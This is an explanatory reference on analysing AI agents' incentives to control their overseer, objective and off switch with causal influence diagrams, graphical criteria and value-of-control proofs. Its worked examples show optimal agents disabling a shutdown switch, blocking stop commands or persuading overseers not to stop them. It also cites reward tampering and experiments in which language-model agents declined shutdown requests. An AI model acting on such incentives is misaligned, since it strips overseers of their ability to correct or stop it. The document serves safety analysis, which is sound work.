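# Finding an AI agent's incentives to control its overseer, objective and off switch with causal diagrams

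## What a control incentive is and the causal models used to find one

An AI agent that pursues a goal usually works under an overseer, a person or system entitled to instruct it, correct it or stop it. The agent has a control incentive when it can do better on its goal by influencing something the overseer relies on, such as an off switch, an instruction or the function that computes the agent's reward. Researchers can use causal influence diagrams to find such incentives from the structure of a situation, without studying the agent's internal workings. These diagrams combine two older tools: influence diagrams, which decision analysts draw to help people choose well, and structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about cause and effect. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used the combination to predict what a trained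 system will do, rather than to advise a decision-maker.

### The off-switch worry

The best-known early statement of the worry is *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued that without precautions a chess robot will resist its owner's attempts to turn it off. A robot that is off plays no chess, so actions that keep it running rate higher by the robot's own measure. The argument doesn't depend on a survival instinct, and little of it is specific to chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) extended it to almost any simple goal, with odd exceptions such as the goal of turning oneself off.

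An agent's incentive to tamper with its score likewise depends on exactly how its utility is defined. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described a robot with an internal register that counts the chess games it has won. If the robot's utility is the number in the register, it does best by raising that number directly, without playing. If its utility is the number of games it actually wins, it gains nothing by tampering with the register.

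Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) formalize the off-switch argument in *Corrigibility*. Their agent acts once, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. It has one utility function if they don't press the button and another, which rewards shutting down, if they do. Suppose one possible first action sacrifices some utility but makes a press less likely. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent prefers that action if the reward for shutting down is below a certain threshold. If the reward is too high, the agent will instead sacrifice utility to cause a press.

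A later theorem by Elliott Thornley, restated in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), has the same form. An agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent it from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press it. One of Thornley's assumptions is that the agent cares only about the prospects that follow, not about whether it has manipulated the button.

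There is no consensus on how serious the danger is. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, attributed this to the case for risk relying on speculation about future systems. Part of the question can now be tested experimentally. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method that inserts shutdown requests into recorded runs of language-model agents and lets the agent verify that a request is genuine. The reasons agents gave for not complying included the priority of the task and doubts about the request's authority.

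### Why the question needs a causal model

All of these arguments depend on what the agent's action causes, not just on which events tend to occur together. Soares and colleagues ran into this difference when they tried to make their agent indifferent to the button. They adjusted its utility so that it expects the same amount whether or not the programmers press the button. The adjusted agent ranks its actions by how well things go *given that* the button stays unpressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10 and just watching the toss at 5, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. Soares and colleagues compare this to an old objection to evidential decision theory, under which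 a person picks the act that would be the best news. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning, about what an act would change, might fix the problem.

An agent's incentives depend on its environment as well as its goal. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pilot with an incentive to move to a safe altitude, which is different in an aeroplane and in a helicopter. It also cites a 2019 argument by Miller and colleagues that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. An overview by Everitt, Fox and colleagues for the Causal Incentives Working Group calls a causal model strictly necessary for a full incentive analysis. This goes slightly beyond what has been proved, since the overview leaves to future work which incentives the result covers.

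### An agent, an overseer and a stop signal

A small example, invented for this reference, will illustrate the definitions. An overseer supervises an agent as it works on a task. With probability 0.4 the overseer wants to stop the agent, written W = 1; otherwise W = 0. The agent makes one decision, D, which is whether to leave the off switch alone or disable it. The switch's stop signal, B, is 1 if sent and 0 if not. If the agent leaves the switch alone, B equals W. If the agent disables the switch, B is 0 whatever the overseer wants. The agent's utility, U, is 10 if B = 0, because it finishes its task, and 0 if B = 1. Disabling the switch also lowers the agent's utility by c, which might stand for time or effort.

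| Agent's decision D | Overseer's wish W | Stop signal B | Utility U |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave | 0 (probability 0.6) | 0 | 10 |
| leave | 1 (probability 0.4) | 1 | 0 |
| disable | 0 (probability 0.6) | 0 | 10 − c |
| disable | 1 (probability 0.4) | 0 | 10 − c |

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model has four parts. The *endogenous* variables are the ones the analyst wants to reason about. The *exogenous* variables are independent random inputs that represent everything the model leaves out. The third part is a probability distribution over these inputs. The fourth is a set of *structural functions*, one for each endogenous variable, which calculate its value from its direct causes and its own random input. No variable can depend on itself, even through other variables. All the randomness comes from the exogenous variables, so their values determine all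 the others.

Suppose for the moment that the agent always leaves the switch alone. The example is then a structural causal model with these functions:

- W = E_W, where the random input E_W is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise
- D = leave
- B = W if D = leave, and 0 if D = disable
- U = 10 × (1 − B), less c if D = disable

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the structural function of X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from observing that X equals x. Someone who observes B = 1 in this model can be certain that the overseer wanted to stop the agent, since nothing else sets off the signal. If a technician forces the signal on, which is do(B = 1), the probability that the overseer wanted a stop is still 0.4, because B has no effect on W. W does affect B, so do(W = 1) makes B = 1. A *soft* intervention replaces a variable's function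 with another function of the same causes instead of a constant. For example, one could rewire the switch so that B equals W even when the agent tries to disable the switch.

The *potential response* X_d is the value that X would take under the intervention do(D = d), with the random inputs unchanged. In the example, B_leave equals W and B_disable equals 0. These differ only when the overseer wants to stop the agent, which happens in 40 per cent of cases. B_leave is then 1 and B_disable is 0, so disabling the switch changes the signal.

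Probabilities alone would not support that last statement, because it compares two versions of the same case. Suppose two faulty switches each depend on a fair coin. The first switch's signal is on if the coin lands heads, whatever the agent does. The second's is on for heads if the agent leaves the switch alone and on for tails if the agent disables it. Both switches give a stop signal half the time under either decision, so no experiment that sets D and records B can tell them apart. Yet disabling the switch always changes the second signal and never changes the first. A structural causal model can distinguish the two because it includes the functions as well as the probabilities. As Carey notes, though, some of what such a model implies cannot be tested by experiment.

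Potential responses can also nest. The expression U_(B_disable) denotes the utility the agent would get if the signal took the value it has under disabling while the decision stayed at "leave". In the example this is always 10, because the signal never comes on and the agent loses no utility from tampering. Nesting lets an analyst split the effect of disabling into two parts. Leaving the switch alone yields 6 on average. The change in the signal raises this by 4, to 10, and tampering then directly lowers it by c.

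### Adding decisions and utilities

So far the model has treated the agent's choice as another fixed function. A causal influence diagram (CID) marks it as a decision instead. The diagram is a graph of nodes and arrows in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Each node is a decision, a utility, or one of the other variables, which Everitt and colleagues call structure nodes. By convention, no arrow leaves a utility node.

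An arrow into a structure or utility node shows direct causal influence. An arrow into a decision is an *information link* and shows what the agent observes before it decides. The example has a decision node D, a utility node U, structure nodes W and B, and four arrows:

- W → B, because the overseer's wish feeds the stop signal
- D → B, because the agent can disable the switch
- B → U, because a stopped agent loses the 10
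- D → U, because disabling has a cost of its own

No arrow enters D, so the agent decides without learning what the overseer wants.

Ordinary influence diagrams look the same, but as Carey explains, their arrows carry causal meaning only downstream of a decision. An ordinary diagram of the example would show what happens to B and U when the agent changes D, but not what happens when somebody intervenes on W. An analyst who wants to know what the agent would gain from controlling W or B needs every arrow to be causal.

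A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") is a CID plus random inputs, their probabilities, and a structural function for every node except the decisions. The agent supplies the missing function, called a *policy*, which takes whatever the agent observes and returns a decision. The policy can also take a random input of its own, which lets the agent randomise. With a policy in place, the SCIM becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions and potential responses work as before.

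An *optimal policy* is one that maximises expected utility, summed over the utility nodes if there are several. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Disabling it gives 10 − c for certain. An agent that disables the switch with probability q has expected utility 6 + q(4 − c), so randomising never beats the better of the two pure choices. The only optimal policy is to disable the switch if c is below 4 and to leave it alone if c is above 4. If c is exactly 4, every policy is optimal.

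If a stopped agent receives a payoff s instead of 0, disabling is better when 10 − c exceeds 6 + 0.4s, that is, when s is below 10 − 2.5c. The formula that Soares and colleagues derived gives the same bound. With s = 0, the condition reduces to c below 4. Thornley assumes that the agent is indifferent to the act of tampering, which corresponds to c = 0. In that case, disabling is better for any s below 10.

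Treating the agent as optimal is an idealisation. Carey, Langlois and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly and assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. The analysis also takes the graph as given, which is why *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes it as descriptive.

### What a test on the diagram can establish

Often an analyst can draw the arrows but doesn't know the numbers. The analyst can then use a *graphical criterion*, a rule for determining some property of a decision problem from the diagram alone. Two properties are of interest for off switches. *Value of control* is the extra expected utility the agent could get if it could also choose how a given variable behaves. An *instrumental control incentive* is present when the agent's own decision changes its expected utility through that variable.

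Three terms describe how such rules perform:

- A diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it.
- A graphical test is *sound* if it never rules out an incentive that some model with the diagram has.
- A graphical test is *complete* if it rules out every incentive that no model with the diagram has.

The diagram of the overseer and the switch admits an incentive to control B, since the model with the numbers above has one. If the overseer instead wants to stop the agent with probability 0 rather than 0.4, the arrows stay the same, but the stop signal is 0 whether or not the agent touches the switch, so the agent gains nothing by controlling it.

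## Drawing the diagram of an agent, its overseer and its off switch

A mistake in the diagram carries over into the results of the graphical tests. The four-node diagram of the overseer and the switch was easy to draw because the example was fictional. For a real system, the analyst has to choose which variables to include and justify each arrow they draw or leave out. It helps to work in a fixed order, starting with the agent's decision and its utility.

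### The decision

The analyst first picks the decision to examine and draws it as D. If the agent acts many times, the analyst can hold the agent's policy fixed at every other decision or treat the whole sequence of decisions as one choice.

Overseers and other AI systems make decisions too, but the analyst can often draw these as structure nodes. Carey draws a human's shutdown request this way to keep the focus on the agent's decision problem. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) did the same for earlier AI systems that help to train a later one. They found that drawing these systems as agents complicated the diagram without adding much insight. But a structure node follows a fixed function, so an overseer drawn this way doesn't become more vigilant when the agent gains a new way to disable the switch.

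### The utility

The utility node U holds the quantity that training or design pushes the agent to maximise. What the designers hope for doesn't belong there.

Carey's running example is a chatbot whose developers train it to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that the person doesn't ask it to stop, or ignore a request to stop by opening a new chat window. The utility U in Carey's diagram is the person's, which is 1 if the chatbot keeps going and the person values the conversation, −1 if it keeps going and the person doesn't, and 0 if it shuts down. Carey uses this utility to judge whether the chatbot's behaviour benefits the person. To find the chatbot's incentives, the analyst has to replace U with conversation time, because an agent maximising the person's utility would want to shut down whenever the person was better off without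 it.

An agent may receive no reward once its developers have deployed it and frozen its policy. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues therefore call the agent's utility a useful kind of fiction, because the agent still acts as if it were maximising the reward it had in training.

Sometimes more than one variable could serve as the utility, U. Carey gives the example of a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Its action changes the next state of the environment, and the reward depends on that state. If the analyst makes the reward the utility, the next state lies on a path from the decision to the utility, and the test finds an incentive to control it. If the analyst makes the estimate the utility, no arrow leads to it from the next state, because the estimate depends only on the current state and the action,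 and the test finds no control incentive. The program is the same in both cases, and Carey warns that its effect on the next state may be just as well adapted to its objective when the estimate is the utility.

An overview by Everitt and colleagues describes a similar problem in actor-critic systems, in which one component chooses actions and another scores them. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, although it doesn't meet the single-agent definition of an instrumental control incentive. Since training fits the estimates to the reward, it is more cautious to use the reward as the utility.

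### The overseer's wish, the command and the signal

In the original example, W stood for the overseer's wish and had an arrow straight to the stop signal B. In practice the overseer wants to stop the agent (W), issues a command (C), and the agent's hardware or software receives a signal (B). An agent could interfere at any of these points, by talking the overseer out of stopping it, locking the console used to issue the command, or blocking the signal on its way. An analyst who draws a single node called "stop" would get one result for all three and couldn't tell whether to protect the overseer, the console or the signal.

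Carey draws the human's request, the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate nodes. The diagram can then represent an agent that decides to obey but can't shut down fully because it earlier created other agents that won't stop. It can also represent a human who pulls the plug, so that the request takes effect whatever the agent decides.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues describe a trade-off between representing many details and showing the big picture, so there's no single correct level of detail. For off switches, a reasonable rule is to split a node whenever the agent might influence one part of it without the other. The same rule applies to the function that scores the agent. If the analyst leaves it inside the utility node as a fixed formula, the analyst is assuming that the agent can't change it.

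The analyst can also leave variables out, within limits. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues omitted the learned reward model from one of their diagrams for simplicity. They had to keep the human's hidden preferences, which influence every piece of feedback the human gives and so explain why the pieces are correlated. Likewise, if the overseer's wish, W, affects both the command and a rating the overseer later gives the agent, W has to stay in the diagram.

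### Time and information links

If the agent sees what the overseer wants and then argues about it, the wish influences the decision and the decision influences the wish, which would create a cycle in the diagram. Giving each variable a time removes the cycle. The overseer's first wish W₁ has arrows to the agent's decision D and to the later wish W₂, and D has an arrow to W₂. The recommender system that Everitt and colleagues analyse in *Agent Incentives* has the same structure, with separate nodes for a user's original opinions and influenced opinions. The system's choice of posts can affect only the influenced opinions.

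For longer interactions, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw one state, one action and one reward for each time step. They show three steps, which is enough to make the pattern clear. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) also shows three steps, but splits each state into an input terminal, through which people can change the agent's objective, and the rest of the world.

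With the variables in order, the analyst draws an information link to the decision from each variable the agent observes before deciding. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The system sees the person's step count but not their physical activity, so only the step count gets an information link. The person's resulting fitness can't have one, because it comes after the recommendation.

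These links can change what the agent does. In the switch example, disabling the switch lowers the agent's utility by c. An agent that decides without knowing the overseer's wish disables the switch only if c is below 4. If the agent sees the command in time to block the signal, it can leave the switch alone in the 60 per cent of cases with no command and disable it only when a command comes. Its expected utility is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10 − c), or 10 − 0.4c, and disabling the switch after a command is worthwhile for any c below 10. At c = 5, the uninformed agent never disables the switch, while the informed one disables it every time the overseer tries to use it.

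The diagram should include observations that the designers didn't intend but the agent could plausibly make. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues compare such an observation to a poker player sneaking a look at an opponent's cards. Past rewards are another common observation, and they matter when the agent doesn't already know how its environment or its reward works. Some of the 2019 diagrams have arrows directly from past utility nodes to later decisions. A later convention allows no arrows out of utility nodes, so the analyst can instead add a structure node for the reward the agent sees.

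### The causal arrows

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give the general rule that a directed path should run from X to Y if and only if an outside intervention on X could affect Y. This rule guides the remaining arrows. If two variables remain correlated once certain others are known, the diagram must also contain a connection that would explain the correlation, such as a common cause.

Some arrows follow from the design, while others are claims about people or security. For an agent that acts before the overseer decides, the arrows might be as follows.

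| Arrow | Meaning | How to find out whether it exists |
|---|---|---|
| W → C | The overseer's wish leads to a command | Procedures for overseers |
| C → B | The command sets off the signal | Design of the switch |
| B → U | A stopped agent loses utility | Definition of the reward |
| D → B | The agent can block the signal | Permissions, and attempts to get around them |
| D → C | The agent can prevent the command | Access to the console |
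| D → W | The agent can change the overseer's mind | Experiments with people |

Carey considers the tests ideal when experts know the causal relationships but not the exact numbers. When experimental data is abundant, it may be better to measure the behaviour of interest directly. Some situations don't fit any fixed graph. For example, if an agent may or may not copy itself, the copy's off switch exists only in some outcomes.

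Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. An arrow from D to B means that the decision may, but need not, affect the signal. If no arrow or chain of arrows leads from D to B, the decision cannot affect the signal in any model with that diagram. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* omits the arrows from the input terminal to the next state of the rest of the world because one of its constraints rules out that influence, so the diagram is accurate only while the constraint holds.

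It can be hard to foresee which arrows exist. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues note that the right sequence of inputs can make the game *Super Mario* run arbitrary code. An agent playing the game could in principle use this to rewrite its own reward, but few analysts would have drawn an arrow from the controller to the reward function.

### What a missing arrow does to the verdict

Suppose the agent in the example has a third option, which is to argue that it should be allowed to continue. Arguing costs it 1 and persuades three out of four overseers who wanted to stop it, so the probability that the overseer wants a stop falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Disabling the switch costs 5, and the agent doesn't see the command in advance. The expected utilities are then:

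- leave the switch alone: 0.6 × 10 = 6
- disable it: 10 − 5 = 5
- argue: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

The optimal agent argues, and it does so because of the effect on the overseer's wish.

Now suppose the analyst omits the arrow D → W. In this model, arguing can't change the overseer's mind, so it yields only 6 − 1 = 5 and the agent's best option is to leave the switch alone. An instrumental control incentive on W requires a directed path from D through W to U. The model has no such path, so the analyst wrongly concludes that the agent has no such incentive. The test for value of control would still flag W, because the wish affects the utility through the command and the signal. Together, the two results would suggest that the agent would gain if the overseer changed their mind but can't cause this to happen.

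The test is still sound, because the real situation isn't one of the models with the diagram that the analyst drew.

An unnecessary arrow does less damage than a missing one. If overseers never change their minds, a diagram with D → W still fits the facts, and the test raises a false alarm that the analyst can dismiss by checking how people actually respond. It is therefore better to draw an arrow when in doubt, but if the analyst draws every conceivable arrow, the tests will flag almost everything.

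### Why records of behaviour may not settle an arrow

Suppose that, in an agent's logs, overseers rarely issue a stop command after the agent sends them a long explanation. Long explanations may change overseers' minds, or the agent may write them mostly when the task is going well and the overseers have no wish to stop it anyway. The logs fit both accounts, but only the first involves an arrow from D to W. Developers could tell them apart by varying the length of the explanations at random.

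*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proved that a similar problem affects anyone who designs incentives for people. In one example, a company scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source software, and applicants who learn this contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the score encourages improvement. If good engineers simply tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise the score without raising anyone's skill, which the paper calls gaming. The correlation between contributions and skill can be the same in both cases.

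The proof assumes a solver that is given the statistical distribution of the variables and the effort people need to change each one. It either returns a scoring rule that leads people to improve some target variable or reports that no such rule exists. Suppose two variables are joined by an arrow of unknown direction. The second is the target, people can change the first without effort, and every other change takes too much effort to be worthwhile. If the first variable causes the second, some rule will work, and the solver has to return one. If the second causes the first, changing the first can't improve the second, and the solver has to report failure. Calling the solver once per arrow therefore reveals the direction of every arrow in the graph. Observational data alone isn't always enough to do that, so any method that reliably solves the incentive problem must contain causal knowledge,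 if only implicitly.

The proof assumes that, for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the average value of the effect. This assumption can fail, for instance when the cause changes only how widely the effect varies. Miller and colleagues also say that their proof is not a hardness result as such, since designers can still acquire causal knowledge in the usual ways.

The causal graph isn't sufficient by itself either. A scoring rule that uses only a consequence of skill can still encourage improvement, if people find it easier to raise that consequence together with a cause of skill than to fake the consequence alone. The theorem concerns people who respond to a classifier, not an AI agent with an off switch, but the same difficulty arises with the logs, since two diagrams can fit the same logs and lead to opposite conclusions about the overseer's wish.

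### Published diagrams of safety proposals

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues drew causal influence diagrams for most of the prominent proposals for building safe artificial general intelligence. The four proposals below differ in what the human contributes.

| Proposal | What the human contributes | How the reward arises |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | Feedback on the agent's past behaviour | A model learned from the feedback computes it |
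| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Actions in an environment shared with the agent | It follows directly from the human's preferences, which the agent can't see |
| Question answering | A query | It depends on whether the answer turns out to be correct |
| Debate | A judgement between two AI systems that argue with each other | The system that convinces the human receives it |

Reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning both have an agent learn what a human wants, but their diagrams connect the human's preferences to the reward differently. In reward modelling, every path from the preferences to the reward passes through the human's feedback. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an arrow runs directly from the preferences to the reward, and the agent uses the human's actions only as evidence of those preferences.

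One version of the question-answering diagram adds an arrow from the answer to the state of the world, for cases in which people read the answer and act on it. A system that predicts a company's bankruptcy might then cause the bankruptcy and be rewarded for a correct prediction. The added arrow completes a path from the agent's decision through the state of the world to its reward.

Some proposals are hard to capture in a causal diagram. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that one of them, which envisages a large collection of specialised AI services, doesn't naturally fit a view centred on agents. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* draws an agent with a safety layer, but the same diagram fits the baseline agent without the layer equally well, because the difference is in the functions, which the graph doesn't show. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*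 (2021) reports that a broader attempt to draw indifference methods, such as the adjusted utility that Soares and colleagues tried, was much harder than expected. Earlier diagrams had shown agents that used these methods, but the graph structure didn't reveal this.

### Software for the analysis

Once the diagram is complete, software can do part of the analysis. Fox and colleagues released PyCID in 2021. Everitt and colleagues describe it in *Agent Incentives* as an open-source Python implementation of causal influence diagrams, and Carey mentions it as a tool for automated analysis of models with several agents. The graphical tests are well suited to a program because they consist of removing certain arrows and searching for paths, which is tedious and error-prone by hand in a diagram with many time steps. The analyst still has to choose the nodes and arrows. If the diagram omits D → W,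 the program will find no incentive to control the overseer's wish, and neither will a person applying the same tests.

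## Testing whether control of a variable would be worth anything to the agent

After drawing the diagram, the analyst can take each variable in turn and ask whether the agent would get more reward if it could also decide how that variable behaves. At this stage it doesn't matter whether the agent can influence the variable. The diagram may lack an arrow that exists in reality, so it helps to know which variables the agent would benefit from controlling if it found a way.

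### The definition

Suppose that the agent, besides choosing its policy π, could make a soft intervention on a variable X, replacing X's function with another function g of the same inputs. The value of control of X is the resulting improvement in the best expected utility:

VoC(X) = max over π and g of E[U under π and g] − max over π of E[U under π]

The value is never negative, because the agent can always pick the function that X already had.

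In the overseer and switch example, suppose that disabling the switch lowers the agent's utility by c = 1. Without any added control, the agent disables the switch and gets a utility of 9. If it could choose the function for the stop signal B, it would set B to 0 in every case, leave the switch alone and get 10, so control of B is worth 1. Control of the overseer's wish W is also worth 1, since an overseer who never wants to stop the agent never sets off the signal. The definition doesn't require that the agent be able to influence W, and here it can't, because no arrow leads from D to W.

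The value of controlling B depends on what the agent can already do. The table shows this value at two costs, both when the agent sees the stop command in time to block the signal and when it doesn't.

| Cost c | Agent sees the command | Best without control of B | Best with control of B | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | yes | 9.6 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 5 | no | 6 | 10 | 4 |
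| 5 | yes | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The value of control is lower when the agent loses less utility by disabling the switch. If it lost none, the value of control would be zero, because the agent could already get everything that controlling B would give it. A low value of control therefore doesn't show that the switch is secure.

### Where the measure comes from

Decision analysts developed the value of control to identify which uncertain quantities were worth trying to influence. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman (2010) define it as the most a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control a variable's distribution optimally, and they credit the idea to James Matheson's 1990 work. Everitt and colleagues trace it further back, to Ross Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), which introduced an algorithm for finding the best policy directly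 from a diagram.

The wizard changes one variable's function and nothing else. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate how strong this assumption is with the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. Likewise, an agent that wore down its overseer until they stopped objecting might also lower the ratings they later gave it. The value of control for the overseer's wish leaves out this side effect.

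When Everitt, Ortega and colleagues applied the measure to AI agents in 2019, they called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive", because "intervention" suggested a change from outside the model. They avoided "control incentive" because they wanted "incentive" to predict behaviour, and an agent can only act on variables that its decisions affect. The 2021 paper went back to "value of control" and used "control incentive" only for variables the agent can influence.

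### Choosing a function or forcing a value

Control of a variable is more than the power to fix it at one value. For example, suppose a user wants an agent to do a task T, which is equally likely to be task 0 or task 1. The user's command C matches T 80 per cent of the time. The agent sees C, chooses a task D, and earns a utility U of 1 if D matches T and 0 otherwise. The arrows in the diagram are T → C, C → D, T → U and D → U. The agent's best policy is to follow the command, which earns 0.8 on average.

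If the agent could choose the function for C, it would always make C equal to T. It would then earn 1, so control of the command is worth 0.2. If the agent could instead choose how T behaves, it would make the user always want task 0, and it would always do that task. It would again earn 1, so control of the user's wish is also worth 0.2. More generally, if the command is correct with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, each kind of control is worth 1 − p.

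Shachter and Heckerman contrast this with the *value of do*, the value of forcing a variable to its single best value. Forcing T to 0 is worth 0.2, the same as control of T. Forcing C to 0 lowers the agent's payoff to 0.5, because the command no longer carries information and the agent has to guess. An agent that could decline the offer would do so, so the value of do for C is zero. Shachter and Heckerman's example is a company that must set its inventory before it knows the demand. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" doesn't improve its profit, but making the forecast more accurate should.

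*The Value of Information and Control*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, calculates the value of control in a similar case. An agent has to decide whether to call the fire department and can first check for smoke. Its best policy has an expected utility of −22.6. If the agent could choose whether there is smoke depending on whether there is a fire, it could make smoke a perfect signal of fire, and its expected utility would rise to −2.0. If it had to choose without knowing whether there is a fire, its expected utility would fall to −23.2, because smoke would no longer give it information about the fire.

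Shachter and Heckerman prove that the value of do and the value of control are equal if X has no direct causes or d-separates its direct causes from the utility, a condition explained below. The user's wish T has no direct causes in the diagram, so the two values are equal for T. The command C has a direct cause, T, that also affects the utility by another route, which is why the two values differ for C.

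The benefit of learning that X has taken a good value, which Shachter and Heckerman call the value of revelation, differs from both measures. In their income tax example, a person would be better off if they could choose to pay no tax, but learning that they will pay none probably means they have lost their job. Ezawa (1994), in *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams*, uses "value of control" for the best of a set of values of evidence, which seems closer to revelation than to intervention. Results about the "value of control" in the older literature therefore need checking against the definition each paper uses.

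### The graphical test

Applying the definition requires numbers, but the analyst can often rule out a positive value of control from the diagram alone. To do so, the analyst first deletes the information links the agent does not need, then checks that the remaining diagram has no directed path from X to a utility node.

The first stage relies on *d-separation*, a rule for reading independence off a graph. Take a path between two variables, ignoring the direction of its arrows, and a set of variables whose values are known. The known set blocks the path in either of these cases:

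- The path contains a chain (→ M →) or a fork (← M →), and M is in the set.
- The path contains a collider (→ M ←), and neither M nor anything downstream of M is in the set.

If the set blocks every path between the two variables, it d-separates them, so they are independent given the set in every model with that diagram. The rule for colliders is less intuitive. A burglar and a small earthquake can both set off an alarm, and normally the two are independent. But once someone hears the alarm, learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

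An observation is *nonrequisite* if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate it from every utility node that the decision can affect, and *requisite* otherwise. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the *minimal reduction* of the diagram. Earlier researchers mostly used such deletions to speed up the search for a good policy, while Everitt, Ortega and colleagues use them to study incentives.

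Suppose the agent in the task example also sees a log line L that repeats the command, which adds the arrows C → L and L → D. There are two kinds of path from L to the utility:

- paths that run through the command C, such as L ← C ← T → U, which the known command blocks
- the path L → D → U, which the decision D blocks

L is therefore nonrequisite, and the analyst deletes L → D. The command C is requisite, because the path C ← T → U runs through the user's wish T, which the agent doesn't observe.

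The minimal reduction has no directed path from L to U, so control of the log line has no value in any model with this diagram. Everitt and colleagues credit Shachter with the older condition that a variable can have a positive value of control only if it is an ancestor of a utility node. That condition is correct, but it doesn't rule out the log line, because the original diagram contains the path L → D → U. An agent that reads the log instead of the command can also be optimal here, and tampering with the log would change what that agent does. But no change to the log could raise expected utility above what an agent gets by reading the command. If the designers removed the link C → D, the log line would become the agent's only source of information and would be requisite.

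A variable can be worth observing without being worth controlling. In the fitness example of Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, physical activity dirties a person's gym clothes. Seeing the clothes would help a system that recommends a calorie intake, because dirty clothes are evidence of exercise that a step counter may have missed. Making the clothes dirty some other way would not improve anyone's fitness. In the diagram, an open path connects the clothes to the utility through physical activity, but no directed path leads from the clothes to the utility.

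For the same reason, the second stage of the test needs arrows that are causal and not just statistically accurate. In the off-switch diagram where the agent sees the stop command, an analyst might draw the arrow between the overseer's wish and the command backwards, as C → W. If the command always matches the wish, the probabilities are the same either way. But no arrow would leave W, so the test would rule out any value in controlling the overseer's wish, when the true value of control with c = 1 is 0.4. Everitt and colleagues give an abstract example of the same mistake.

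### Why a negative result is reliable

Everitt and colleagues prove that the test is sound, meaning that if the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to a utility node, the value of control of X is zero in every model with the original diagram.

1. Take any model with the diagram and any new function g for X. Since g has the same inputs as the old function, installing it gives a second model with the same diagram. A policy earns the same in the second model as it does in the first when the agent also has g.
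2. The second model has an optimal policy that ignores every nonrequisite observation.
3. Under this policy, a change in X has no route to the utility. It could travel only along the directed paths in the minimal reduction, and there are none from X. The policy therefore earns the same whether X follows g or its old function.
4. The agent could also use this policy in the original model, so the best it can do there is at least as good as the best it can do with g.
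5. Since g could be any function, no form of control over X helps.

The second step needs its own proof. Once the agent knows its requisite observations, the nonrequisite ones give it no further information about the utility that its decision can affect. A decision that is best for one possible set of nonrequisite observations is therefore best for all of them. So for each combination of requisite observations, the agent can choose one such decision and use it whatever the nonrequisite observations are. Any utility node that the decision can't affect stays the same under every policy.

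Observations that can each be discarded individually can't always be discarded together. Suppose the agent has two identical displays of the user's wish. An agent that can see one gains nothing from the other, but an agent that ignored both would lose information. D-separation handles this case correctly because it depends on the diagram's arrows, not on the probabilities. Each display has an open path to the utility through the user's wish, so both count as requisite. Everitt and colleagues show that when d-separation allows each of several observations to be discarded individually, it also allows them all to be discarded together.

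The published version of the second step has a small gap. It takes an optimal policy and has the agent act as if its nonrequisite observations always had one fixed value. In the log line example, the agent might act as if the log line were 0 when the command is 1. This combination never occurs, so an optimal policy may do anything in response to it, including choosing the wrong task. The theorem still holds, because we can fix the gap by picking, for each combination of requisite observations, a value of the nonrequisite observations that can occur with it.

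### Why the test can't rule out more

The test is also complete, meaning that whenever the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node, at least one model with the diagram gives X a positive value of control. Everitt and colleagues prove this by building such a model, in a way that depends on whether the path passes through the agent's decision.

If the path avoids the decision, every variable takes the value 0 or 1. X is always 0, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0, so the agent earns 0 whatever it does. If it could set X to 1, the 1 would pass along the path and the agent would earn 1.

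The construction needn't produce a sensible system. For the stop signal B in the switch diagram, it produces an agent that earns 1 when the signal is on, the opposite of the agent in the example. The construction proves only that we can't rule out a value of control for B from the arrows alone.

If the path does pass through the decision, X can matter by making one of the agent's observations informative. In a simple example, a hidden source S is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent observes O = X × S, then chooses D from −1, 0 and 1, and its utility is D × S. If X is 0, O is always 0, so the agent's expected utility is 0 whatever it chooses. If X is 1, O equals S, so the agent can set D equal to S and get a utility of 1.

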